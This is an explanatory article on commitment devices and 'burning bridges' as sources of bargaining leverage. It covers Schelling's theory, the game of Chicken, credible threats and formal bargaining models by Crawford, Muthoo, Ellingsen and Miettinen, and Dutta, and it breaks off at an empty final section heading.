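# Commitment devices and burning bridges as sources of bargaining leverage

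## How having fewer options can increase bargaining leverage

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step a bargainer takes in advance to remove one of their own options or make it costly to use. The means of doing this, such as a contract, a public pledge or an agent with fixed instructions, is called a commitment device. If a bargainer can no longer back down, the other side must choose between giving way and accepting a loss for both, so the bargainer may get better terms than if they had kept every option open. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) set out the idea, and game theorists have since worked out when it holds. Its popular name, burning bridges, comes from armies that destroyed the bridge behind them so that they could not retreat. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences,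 adds peacetime cases, including one in which a firm's owners send a manager with limited powers to negotiate for them.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out, extra options never make a person choosing alone worse off, because she can ignore any she dislikes. But they can hurt her when she faces an opponent. If he expects her to retreat whenever she can, he has a reason to keep advancing while her line of retreat is open.

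### The bargaining range

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house sale. Aruna will sell for no less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. The prices in between form the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement. If Aruna and Mohan fail to agree, which is called breakdown, they lose the £20,000 surplus that a sale would create.

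Both of them would gain from a sale at any price inside the range, so the range alone doesn't settle the price. Say they are discussing £58,000. Mohan could hold out for £55,000, knowing that Aruna would accept it rather than lose the sale, and Aruna could hold out for £65,000, knowing that Mohan would pay it rather than lose the house. The same is true of every price inside the range, which is why Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place". Other facts about the two people can push the price up or down. Muthoo expects about £60,000 if they are equally impatient, and £69,000 if Mohan is desperate for a home while Aruna is in no hurry.

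A commitment changes one end of the range of prices that both sides can accept. Suppose Mohan ties up his money so that he cannot pay more than £52,000, and Aruna knows it. The range is now £50,000 to £52,000. Aruna still gains by selling, and Mohan keeps at least £18,000 of the surplus. But if he has misjudged her minimum and fixed his ceiling at £49,000, they cannot agree on a price and the sale fails.

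### The game of Chicken

A player's best response is an action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

The standard example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed straight towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell described it as a sport of reckless young drivers and compared it to the "brinkmanship" of Cold War governments. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row.

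| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **Go straight** | 2, −2 | −10, −10 |

Both swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could then gain 2 by going straight. If the drivers do not randomise, there are two equilibria, and in each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The payoffs do not determine which driver does which. This is the same problem as in the house price example, but with two possible outcomes instead of thousands.

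In a third, mixed equilibrium, both drivers randomise between going straight and swerving. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, going straight yields 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p, and swerving yields −2p. A driver will randomise only if the two are equal, so p must be 0.2, and each driver expects −0.4. Both swerve 64% of the time, exactly one swerves 32% of the time, and they crash 4% of the time. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) analyses the same game with every payoff halved and takes the mixed equilibrium as the reasonable forecast for a real crisis.

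If one driver pulls off the steering wheel and holds it up where the other can see it, the other must choose between −2 from swerving and −10 from crashing, and so swerves. The driver without a wheel gets 2, up from an expected −0.4, while the driver who swerves is worse off, falling from −0.4 to −2. Their combined payoff rises from −0.8 to 0 because there is no longer a risk of a crash.

Suppose instead that one driver removes the wheel below the dashboard, where the other driver can't see it. The other driver still goes straight one time in five, so the driver without a wheel expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, the same as before, and gains nothing by removing the option. But the chance of a crash rises from 4% to 20%, and the other driver's expected payoff falls to −3.6. If both drivers remove their wheels, they crash for certain and get −10 each.

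### Why a harmful threat needs a commitment behind it

The drivers in Chicken act at the same time, but a threat involves an order of play because it is a rule for responding to what someone else does. As Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) define it, carrying out a threat hurts both the party that made it and the party threatened.

In a two-step game, a challenger first decides whether to seize an item the defender holds. If the challenger seizes it, the defender either yields and loses 2 or retaliates and loses 5. The challenger gains 2 if the defender yields and loses 5 if the defender retaliates. If the challenger does nothing, both get 0. We can solve this game by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, then what a player who foresees it would do one step earlier. At the last step, the defender yields because losing 2 is better than losing 5. The challenger foresees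 this and seizes the item. The defender may have promised to retaliate, but keeping that promise would add 3 to the defender's loss.

The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the defender plans to retaliate and the challenger therefore stays put. Each plan is a best response to the other, but only because nobody tests the threat. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be sensible at every point that play could reach. This standard eliminates many equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

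If the defender can fix retaliation in advance, so that no choice remains at the last step, the result reverses. Seizing would now lose the challenger 5, so the challenger does not seize, and the defender loses nothing and never has to retaliate. Retaliation need not be certain. With these payoffs, any known probability above two in seven makes seizing worse for the challenger, on average, than not seizing. The defender does take on a new risk of losing 5 if the challenger seizes anyway. Without the commitment, the defender loses 2 for sure, so certain retaliation is worth fixing only if the chance of seizure under it is below 40%.

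The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a landowner who wants a neighbour's plot and threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant next to it unless the neighbour sells. The plant would spoil the landowner's own property too, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. The landowner then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage as fertiliser, with a clause cancelling the obligation if the landowner's plot doubles in size. The neighbour now has a reason to sell, because the landowner will have to build the plant otherwise.

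### Removing an option, raising its cost and signalling resolve

People use "commitment" loosely for three different things. One is removing an option, as the driver without a steering wheel does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) formalizes this as a "commitment game", in which players first restrict themselves to a subset of their actions and then play with what is left. The subset can hold more than one action, and according to *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022), players in models of this kind often keep several so that they can credibly threaten anyone who departs from the expected course.

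The landowner's contract leaves the option in place but attaches a penalty to it. This is the more common method. According to *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022), credible commitments typically rely on a device that attaches a very large loss to deviation. The penalty must be large enough to change the defender's choice. In the two-step game, suppose the defender signs a contract to pay a penalty for yielding. A penalty of 4 raises the loss from yielding to 6, so retaliation, with a loss of 5, becomes the better choice and the challenger stays put. A penalty of 1 raises the loss from yielding only to 3, so the challenger still seizes, and the defender still yields and must also pay the penalty. Muthoo states the same rule for bargaining in general, that a public demand strengthens a negotiator only if the revoking cost, meaning what the negotiator loses by backing down, is large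 enough. When two sides make incompatible demands, he expects the one with the smaller revoking cost to give way. If both costs are large, stalemate is likely.

Signalling resolve changes what the other side believes and can leave later options unchanged. In Muthoo's example, a union does not know whether a firm's revenue is high or low. A high-revenue firm would rather pay the wage than endure a long strike, so a firm that endures one shows that its revenue is low. It can still raise its offer afterwards. If the union already knew the firm's revenue, the strike would reveal nothing, whereas removing the steering wheel in a game of chicken works even on an opponent who already knows everything about the driver. Burning money, which means publicly destroying some of one's own payoff before a game, also leaves every later action available. Any effect it has comes through forward induction,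 in which the other player infers what someone intends to do next from what they have just given up.

One act can serve more than one of these purposes. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on nuclear deterrence, wrote that the United States gave up options "not just to display our intentions but to adopt those intentions". The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence, because an opponent who backs down before an army that has burned its bridges may be responding to the army's inability to retreat or to what burning the bridges revealed about its commander.

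### Three conditions

A commitment brings leverage only if it is hard to undo, the other side sees and understands it, and it is made before the other side commits itself.

The move must be permanent. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of course notes by Collins, explains that if a player can reverse the move, the game remains as if the player had never made it. In a game of chicken, for example, removing the steering wheel doesn't frighten the other driver if it can be put back on.

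Visibility is harder to define. If nobody can check whether a player has made a commitment, the player could falsely claim to have made one. Even a real and public constraint can fail if the other side does not believe in it. Slantchev imagines a US president who tells a foreign leader that Congress will never ratify a softer treaty. A leader used to ruling alone may not believe that a legislature can bind a president. He then holds out for terms the president cannot give, and the talks collapse.

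Theorists disagree about how clearly the other side must see a commitment for it to work. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation wipes out the advantage of moving first. Suppose a driver is already certain that the other car has its steering wheel. If glimpses are sometimes wrong, the driver will dismiss one that suggests otherwise as a mistake, so taking the wheel off achieves nothing. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. Once those are allowed, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided the noise is small. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking makes the commitment worthless, because an observer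 who can already deduce the first move has no reason to check it. The same paper finds that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. Both negative results need an observer who is sure in advance of what the other side has done, and few real bargainers are. The results seem to me a better warning against relying on perfect equilibrium reasoning than against commitment itself.

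The order of moves depends more on what each side knows than on when it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two firms that fix their plans months apart, without learning of each other's, are in the same position as if they had acted simultaneously. Each side wants to bind itself before the other does, and in the rush both may do so. Slantchev calls this the most important limitation of such tactics after the difficulty of making them visible and irrevocable.

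In the Chicken example, a commitment device that would raise either driver's expected payoff by 2.4 if only that driver had it leaves both worse off when both have it. If both drivers can throw away their steering wheels in full view, and must decide at the same moment, the choice of whether to commit is another game of Chicken. If only one throws the wheel away, that driver gets 2 and the other gets −2. If both do, each gets −10. If neither does, they play the original game and expect −0.4 each. In the mixed equilibrium of this new game, each driver throws the wheel away about 23% of the time and expects roughly −0.77, and the overall chance of a crash rises from 4% to nearly 8%.

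## Schelling's theory of self-binding

Schelling wrote "An Essay on Bargaining" at Yale, after five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations for the US government. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), a short memoir, he traces the idea of self-binding to graduate school, where he read reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself. He then saw the idea at work in the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. The essay came out in 1956, and he reprinted it as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He later became famous as a nuclear strategist, but Fontaine (2024) warns in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* against reading military concerns back into the essay, whose background was haggling between allies over aid.

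Bargainers look for arrangements that benefit them both and decide how to divide the gains. Schelling deals only with the division. He asks which driver backs up when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, and answers that people concede when they think the other side won't. Strength, wealth and skill in debate may therefore not help, and can even hurt. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect its own taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a more capable one.

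### The house bet

Schelling argues that a buyer can convince a seller he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house by making that claim true, even if she knows the house is worth $20,000 to him. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, but that would reduce the house's value to him and gain him nothing. He can avoid this loss by making a bet instead. He signs an enforceable contract with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the contract to the seller.

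Schelling doesn't specify the seller's minimum price, but suppose it is $15,000. Before the bet, the two could have settled anywhere between $15,000 and $20,000. Now any price above $16,000 would cost the buyer more than $21,000, including the $5,000 forfeit, and the house is worth only $20,000 to him. The seller can see that he will refuse to pay more than $16,000, so she accepts that price, which is still $1,000 better for her than no sale. The buyer never pays the forfeit and keeps $4,000 of the surplus.

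The forfeit must be large enough to change the buyer's choice, here about $4,000. If it were only $1,000, the seller could still hold out for nearly $19,000.

The seller can also get around the larger bet, because the third party collects only if the house sells for more than $16,000. She can offer him $100 to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. Once he agrees, the buyer is again willing to pay up to $20,000. Schelling explains that such a forfeit only moves money from one person to another, so if all three can negotiate together, the bargaining range returns to what it was before the bet.

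The bet therefore protects the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. The buyer could bet with many people, making it too expensive for the seller to bring them all into the negotiation. In a footnote on a similar contract between firms, Schelling imagines institutions that specialise in holding such claims and whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. No single seller could tempt them to give up a claim, because doing so even once would damage all their other business.

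### A society in which anyone can commit

Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, which lets him separate the logic of commitment from its practical difficulties. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller knows that she can only accept or refuse, and she accepts. She would have won if she had shouted "$19,000, cross my heart" first. When both sides know each other's limits and can speak instantly, bargaining is just a race to make the first firm offer.

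Now suppose they bargain by post, and the oath binds the writer as soon as he signs the letter. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have been glad to trade at $17,500.

The risk that their letters will cross discourages bargainers from committing themselves, but not enough to prevent deadlock. Suppose the seller's minimum is still $15,000 and the two settle at $17,500 if neither signs. A bargainer who signs gains $4,000 if the other has not signed and nothing if the other has. A bargainer who waits gains $2,500 in the first case and $1,000 in the second. Signing is therefore better when the chance that the other has signed is below 60%. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each signs 60% of the time and they lose the sale 36% of the time.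 Each expects to gain $1,600, compared with $2,500 if neither could sign.

Differences in communication can decide who wins. A bargainer who is known to be unreachable by post has an advantage, because the other side's letter of commitment can't arrive in time to stop him signing his own. Members of the cult that honours the oath also have an advantage over outsiders, because a member's stated price of $16,000 is binding and an outsider's $19,000 isn't.

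### Agents, audiences and principles

Real societies have no such oath, so bargainers look for substitutes. In one of Schelling's examples, a union wants $2 an hour and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the firm could pay $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. The officials can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their posts, or control of the members, by settling for less. In another example, a law fixes the position of American diplomats, and Congress will clearly not meet again in time to change it. Governments also make public statements before a conference to stir up opinion at home against any concession.

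Schelling finds five features common to these cases. The bargainer has to communicate the commitment persuasively as well as make it. Making it is difficult, and neither side knows exactly how strong it is. Both sides may be able to make similar commitments, but seldom equally well. A democratic government, for example, may be able to tie itself to public opinion in ways that a totalitarian one cannot. Finally, a bargainer may commit to a position that the other side cannot meet. If the firm in the wage dispute can really pay no more than $1.90, the union officials' commitment to a higher wage leads to a strike.

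A principal can bind himself through an agent by giving the agent instructions that are hard to change, or by sending a messenger so far away that new orders could not arrive before time runs out. An agent may also make a threat more credible by having different incentives from the principal. A motorist's threat to sue over a minor accident is weak because suing would cost more than it is worth. An insurance company's threat is stronger because the company has to protect its reputation in later claims.

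A bargainer can stake its reputation only if outsiders can see both its opening demand and the final settlement, so its opponent may try to keep the talks secret. It also helps to have other negotiations at stake. A union that deals with many firms can argue that conceding to one would weaken its position with the others, whereas a firm with one plant and one union can't make that argument.

A principle is easier to defend than a number. Nobody would believe that a union could not accept less than $2.07½ an hour, because $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. But the union could commit itself to a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce $2.07½, since abandoning the formula would discredit it in later disputes.

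### Threats, warnings and the last clear chance

Schelling proposes reserving the word "threat" for a statement that the speaker will do something he would rather not do. If he would want to do it anyway, the statement is a warning, though everyday speech may call it a threat. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. Telling him that you will shoot is a threat, because you would rather not. Since the speaker would prefer not to carry out a threat, he needs a commitment to make it credible, while a warning only has to convey true information.

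Luce and Raiffa described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." Schelling rejects this comparison of harms. If I threaten to blow my brains out over your new suit unless you give me the last slice of toast, the threat is absurd only because you don't believe it. If I had arranged to have no choice, you would hand over the toast, just as you would if I had credibly threatened to throw my scrambled eggs at you. He allows that the harm to the threatener matters when the other side might mistakenly ignore a genuine commitment. Later chapters of the book develop threats that deliberately leave something to chance.

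A vague threat is weak because, once the forbidden act has happened, neither side wants the punishment, so both will look for a reason to say the threat doesn't apply. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not set the base figures, so nobody could have checked whether a country had gained or lost. Schelling recommends attaching threats to visible acts and, where possible, dividing the threats into small steps. A country may doubt that a donor would end all aid over some misused money, but it can more easily believe in a small cut for each misuse. If it doesn't, it will learn from the first few cuts, before it has lost much aid.

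Schelling sums up the purpose of commitment with a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance", which holds responsible the party who could still have prevented an accident when the other no longer could. In bargaining, the advantage often goes to the side that can no longer prevent the damage and has left that last chance to the other. Near the end of a session, Congress can attach an unwelcome provision to a bill, so that the president must accept it or lose the whole bill. A government department can spend its annual budget so early that the legislature has to provide more.

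### Defences against a commitment

The surest defence against a threat is to act before anyone can make it. American police officers carried numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase, so a driver had nothing to gain by threatening an officer who had written down the licence number before they spoke. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff in the same way, because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who cannot open it. Schelling's point is that the threatened side can also use commitment if it moves first.

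Another defence is to be unreachable. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't get a message to the family. Schelling even suggests a law confining friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, though he admits it may be impractical. But being unreachable helps only if the other side knows about it before committing itself. If the threat is already binding, being unreachable just ensures that both sides suffer.

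A threatened person can also share the risk with others. A driver who is visibly insured against every kind of loss has no reason to avoid a collision, so other drivers can't intimidate him by refusing to give way. Schelling adds that a second driver couldn't copy this defence, because no company would insure him once the first had full cover.

If the other side has already committed itself, a negotiator may still be able to change what the commitment means, which Schelling calls casuistry. A negotiator facing a demand based on "productivity" can show that the word has several meanings, until the opponent's supporters can no longer tell whether he has kept his word. Casuistry can also help an opponent who wants to give way but is afraid of looking weak, by showing him that a moderate concession is consistent with what he said before. The negotiator must not then treat the concession as a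 surrender, or the opponent won't make it.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applies his theory of self-binding to the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, the Soviet government declared that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of a war. When President Kennedy announced a naval blockade in October, the Soviet government called the blockade piracy against Cuba, a charge that did not require a Soviet military response. Schelling reads this as an attempt to dismantle a commitment that had never been complete. He also advises American officials to stop talking as if an attack on China would be the same to Moscow as an attack on Russia. If Soviet leaders believed that everyone expected them to respond to an attack on China, they would be obliged to, and the United States would have given them a commitment they could not easily have made themselves.

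### The burned bridge

Schelling's 1956 essay mentions burning bridges only in passing, but he develops the image in *Arms and Influence*. If there is a bridge behind you, an enemy may keep advancing until you must either run or fight, and by then running is your best choice. Once you have burned the bridge, you can't retreat even if you would prefer to, so the enemy must choose between stopping and starting a battle.

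Schelling accepts the usual military advice to keep the initiative and have plenty of options, but he adds the contrary principle that some options are an embarrassment. The Greek general Xenophon followed both. To deter an attack, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. When he had to attack a hill, he left the defenders a way out so that they would not fight to the end.

Burning a bridge can also commit an ally. In the 1950s, the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island that they could hardly have evacuated under fire. If the Communists attacked, the troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them. Schelling calls this a shrewd move by Chiang, though it gave the United States a commitment it might not have wanted.

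Schelling uses Berlin to illustrate a commitment with gaps. Western troops occupied a precisely defined part of the city, and the Soviet army left it alone. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vague, and when the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments chose to interpret their obligations leniently. Schelling thinks the wall might not have gone up if they had been obliged to knock it down. This is conjecture, and none of these cases tests the theory, because Soviet or Chinese leaders may have held back for other reasons. In the essay, he had warned that an observer can seldom tell whether a bargainer is using the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

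Fontaine sees a further difficulty in extending the theory from aid talks to the Cold War. Allies generally treat negotiation as normal and disagree only about terms, while enemies may disagree about whether to negotiate at all. Leaving the last clear chance to an opponent works only if the opponent would rather settle than fight. A general cannot always assume this about an opposing army, as a donor usually can about a country asking for aid.

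### The effect on game theory

Most game theorists of the 1950s studied games in coalitional form, which records only how much each group of players could secure by cooperating. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, this form left out details that Schelling's examples depended on, such as who moves first, who knows what and who can make a binding commitment. Nash had already defined his equilibrium for players who choose separately, but it was not yet the standard method.

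Myerson credits the book with helping to change that, citing two theorists who led the change. In 1961 John Harsanyi, responding to Schelling's criticism, promised in a footnote to extend his theory to games without binding agreements. In 1964 Selten noted that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, which the cooperative approach had assumed away. Over the next two decades, Harsanyi, Selten and others developed ways to analyse games with private information and sequential moves. Myerson wrote his paper for a conference in Schelling's honour, so its praise is unsurprising, but what Harsanyi and Selten wrote in the 1960s is good evidence that Schelling influenced them.

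Schelling himself was less satisfied. In a preface to the 1980 edition, he wrote that he had hoped to turn game theory towards practical problems but had come to think that hope was mistaken. He said that game theorists, with a few exceptions, had stayed at the mathematical frontier.

### Usher's objection

The economist Dan Usher admires Schelling's essay but doubts that it amounts to a theory of bargaining. Usher (2008) points out in *Mysterious Bargaining* that the essay makes no formal prediction of how bargainers will divide a sum of money. He writes that most of the money may go to whoever first makes and communicates a commitment, but that it is virtually impossible to say beforehand who that will be.

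The best reply to Usher's complaint is in a footnote to Schelling's essay. Schelling calls it "a remarkable institutional fact" that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. If they had one, as in the "cross my heart" society, only speed and communication would matter, and the complaint would be hard to answer. Because they don't, an observer can often see before the talks begin that one side has means of commitment the other lacks, such as an agent with fixed instructions, a watching public, or a dozen similar negotiations to protect. Schelling predicts that this side will do better, and that an agreement to keep the talks secret will reduce its advantage. Researchers can check both predictions, although neither gives an exact price.

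This reply fails where both sides have equally good devices. The essay then implies only that one side may win or both may deadlock, and Usher is right that the outcome can't be predicted from it. He also objects to later models that rule out non-negotiable threats by requiring every step of a plan to be in the bargainer's interest when the time comes to take it. That requirement, Selten's subgame perfection, excludes bare declarations but allows the house bet, provided that the model includes signing the contract as a move, because after signing, the buyer prefers to walk away from a price of $17,000.

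## Mathematical models of bargainers who can commit

Schelling's essay leaves open what happens when both sides can bind themselves equally well. Game theorists have since made definite predictions for this case, but the predictions conflict. In some models, the bargainers divide the surplus at once and waste none of it, while in others they lose most of it. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how a commitment works.

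Most of these models build on a demand game that John Nash published in 1953. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie of size 1. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Neither player can revise their demand, so each demand is a perfect commitment.

The game has too many equilibria to single out one division. Any two demands that add up to exactly 1 form an equilibrium, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. Two demands for the whole pie also form one, since a player who asked for less would still get nothing. Nash narrowed these down by making the players slightly unsure which demands were compatible. This selects the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal.

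### Backing down at a cost

Nash's players can never back down from their demands, but in Vincent Crawford's 1982 model they can. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) calls Crawford's work the first formal analysis of Schelling's tactics. In the model, both players announce demands. If these are incompatible, each player privately learns their own cost of backing down, then decides whether to stick to the demand or accept what the other has offered. The cost doesn't depend on how much the player concedes. In the simplest version, it is either zero or larger than the whole pie, so a player can either back down freely or would always lose by doing so.

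To see why this produces breakdown, suppose Aruna and Mohan are about to demand 0.5 each, and each has a 10% chance of being unable to back down if their demands are incompatible. Aruna considers asking for 0.55 instead. In Dutta's version of the model, if both players back down, each takes what the other offered and they split the remainder equally.

- If only Aruna is stuck (9% of the time), Mohan gives way and she gets 0.55.
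- If only Mohan is stuck (9%), she gives way and gets 0.5.
- If neither is stuck (81%), both back down and she gets 0.525.
- If both are stuck (1%), they get nothing.

Her average is about 0.52, so the higher demand is worth the risk of breakdown. Mohan can reason the same way, so the even split is not stable. Dutta proves that when the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium of this version carries some risk of breakdown. When the chance is higher, the players may avoid breakdown, but an equilibrium with some risk of it always exists.

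Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, changed both of Crawford's assumptions about the cost of revoking a commitment. Both players know the revoking costs before they make their demands, and the cost rises with the size of the concession. If the demands are incompatible, the Nash bargaining solution determines the outcome, taking these costs into account. Each player can therefore predict the outcome of any pair of demands, and has no reason to make an incompatible demand in the hope that the other will be free to concede. The model has a single equilibrium, in which the demands are compatible and neither player incurs a revoking cost.

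The costs still affect who gets what, because a player's share rises with their own marginal revoking cost, the cost of conceding a little more. Suppose Aruna loses 4 for every unit she concedes, on top of the unit itself, and Mohan loses 1. Their shares are in the ratio of 1 + 4 to 1 + 1, so she gets about 0.71 of the pie and he gets about 0.29. With equal costs, they would split it evenly.

### When commitment attempts can fail

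In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a model with a much bleaker result. Before talks begin, each negotiator either attempts to commit to a share of the pie, at a small cost c, or stays flexible. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q, regardless of the size of the demand or whether the other side's attempt succeeds. If only one negotiator is committed, the other accepts what is left. If neither is committed, they divide the pie in a proportion fixed in advance. If both are committed to incompatible demands, the talks break down.

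When q is below 1 and the cost is small enough, both negotiators try to commit to demanding the whole pie, and talks break down with probability q². Suppose q is 0.8, two uncommitted negotiators split the pie evenly, and the cost is negligible. The first number in each cell is Aruna's expected share.

| | Mohan attempts | Mohan stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Aruna attempts** | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.9, 0.1 |
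| **Aruna stays flexible** | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If only Aruna tries to commit, she gets everything 80% of the time and half otherwise, an average of 0.9. If both try, she gets 1 when only she is bound (16% of the time) and 0.5 when neither is bound (4%), an average of 0.18. Each does better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try. The talks then break down 64% of the time, and each averages 0.18 instead of the 0.5 they would get if neither tried.

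A more reliable commitment device makes this worse. When both bargainers try to commit, each expects (1 − q²)/2, so if q were only 0.2, each would expect 0.48 and the talks would fail 4% of the time. In Schelling's examples, a bargainer gains from a more reliable device when the other side lacks one, but here both sides have the same device and would both be better off if it seldom worked.

Ellingsen and Miettinen derived the prediction by iterated strict dominance, which means repeatedly striking out any plan that does worse than some other plan against everything the opponent might still do. The prediction therefore doesn't require the players to coordinate on one equilibrium among many. It does depend on commitment having a small cost. If commitment were free, Aruna and Mohan could each commit to exactly 0.5, and neither would gain by changing. With a small cost, Mohan would rather stay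 flexible and save his money, since he will get 0.5 from Aruna anyway. But once he is flexible, she should commit to demanding everything. When commitment is free, Ellingsen and Miettinen needed a weaker test, which also strikes out plans that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

The value of attempting to commit also depends on how often devices fail. Against an opponent who is trying for the whole pie, an attempt adds q(1 − q)/2 to a negotiator's expected share, which is 0.08 in the example. The gain comes from cases in which the opponent's device fails and the negotiator's own does not. If devices never fail, the gain is zero and even a tiny cost makes it better to stay flexible. Three outcomes then remain. In two of them, one side commits and takes everything. In the third, both sides choose at random whether to commit, and breakdown is very likely. With a cost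 of 0.01 and an even split between flexible negotiators, each commits 98% of the time and the talks fail 96% of the time.

### How a greedy demand strengthens the other side

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a demand for the whole pie is as likely to bind as a demand for half. Rohan Dutta has questioned this assumption in a series of papers. In his models, a bargainer sticks to a demand only if sticking is better than conceding, which depends on how much the other side's demand leaves for them.

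Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analyses a simple case in which the costs of conceding are known and rise with the size of the concession. Suppose again that conceding costs Aruna 4 per unit and Mohan 1, and that they are about to agree on 0.9 for her and 0.1 for him. Mohan then raises his demand to 0.25, so the two demands exceed the pie by 0.15. Aruna's demand leaves him only 0.1, and backing down would cost him 0.15, so he prefers no deal and will not back down. If Aruna backs down, she gets 0.75 at a cost of 0.6, which is better than no deal, so she does.

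If they were about to agree on 0.75 for Aruna and 0.25 for Mohan, the trick would fail. Mohan would have to raise his demand by more than 0.25 before he preferred no deal to backing down, but Aruna would refuse to concede once he raised it by 0.15. With these costs, the agreements that survive such challenges give Aruna between 0.67 and 0.83. If both costs were ten times higher, the range would shrink to between 0.78 and 0.80.

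Much of the conflict disappears when the cost of backing down from a demand is uncertain. In Dutta's 2011 model, these costs become public after the players make their demands but before anyone has to concede. His example is Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption law in India. Nobody knew at first whether the public would side with Hazare or the government, but polls and rallies soon showed that Hazare had far more supporters to disappoint, and the government backed down. If costs can range from zero to more than the value of the pie, and each player observes them with a very small error, no player demands everything in equilibrium. If both players face the same uncertain cost, bargaining never breaks down. After incompatible demands, either the cost is so high that both players stick to their demands or the greedier one gives way, so each would rather have made the smaller demand.

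If the two players' costs are independent, Dutta can rule out breakdown only when the costs tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution. If costs can only be zero or prohibitive, as in the simple version of Crawford's model, breakdown can occur in equilibrium even when both players can see the costs.

Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023; journal version 2024) extends the analysis to talks that can go on indefinitely. In each round, the players make demands and, if these are incompatible, decide whether to concede, which carries a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. If neither concedes, they lose some value through delay and start a new round with new demands. Dutta first considers bargainers who know each other well enough to avoid settling into a pattern that is worse for both than another they expect to follow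 later. These bargainers agree immediately. As the penalty for conceding becomes steeper, the range of possible agreements shrinks to a single division, which is a Kalai solution.

The Kalai solution, proposed by Ehud Kalai in 1977, fixes a ratio between the two players' gains and selects the best feasible agreement with that ratio. In Dutta's model, the ratio depends on the players' relative losses from conceding and on their patience. Suppose a pie received one round later is worth 95% as much to Aruna and 90% as much to Mohan. She loses half as much from delay as he does, so if their losses from conceding are equal, she gets two thirds of the pie.

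The Kalai and Nash solutions can differ sharply. Suppose two equally patient players with equal revoking costs divide 100 chips, each worth $3 to the first player and $1 to the second. The Nash solution gives each player 50 chips. The Kalai solution gives them equal gains of $75, so the first player gets 25 chips and the second gets 75. The player who values the chips more gets fewer because the cost of backing down depends on how many chips a player concedes, not on their value to that player. For example, voters may punish a politician for retreating regardless of how much the politician cared about the issue.

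Bargainers who are less familiar with each other may take several rounds to agree. They start with extreme demands and soften them, as real negotiators often do, although there is a limit to how long this can delay agreement. All of this assumes that a player is penalized for conceding during a round but not for asking for less in the next one. Dutta defends the assumption with the example of talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters in the 1980s. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise, but they avoided the subject in a later round and so in effect retreated from the claim. The assumption suits complicated negotiations better than a dispute over a single number, such as a wage, where anyone can see that the demand has fallen.

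### Weak commitments and stubborn opponents

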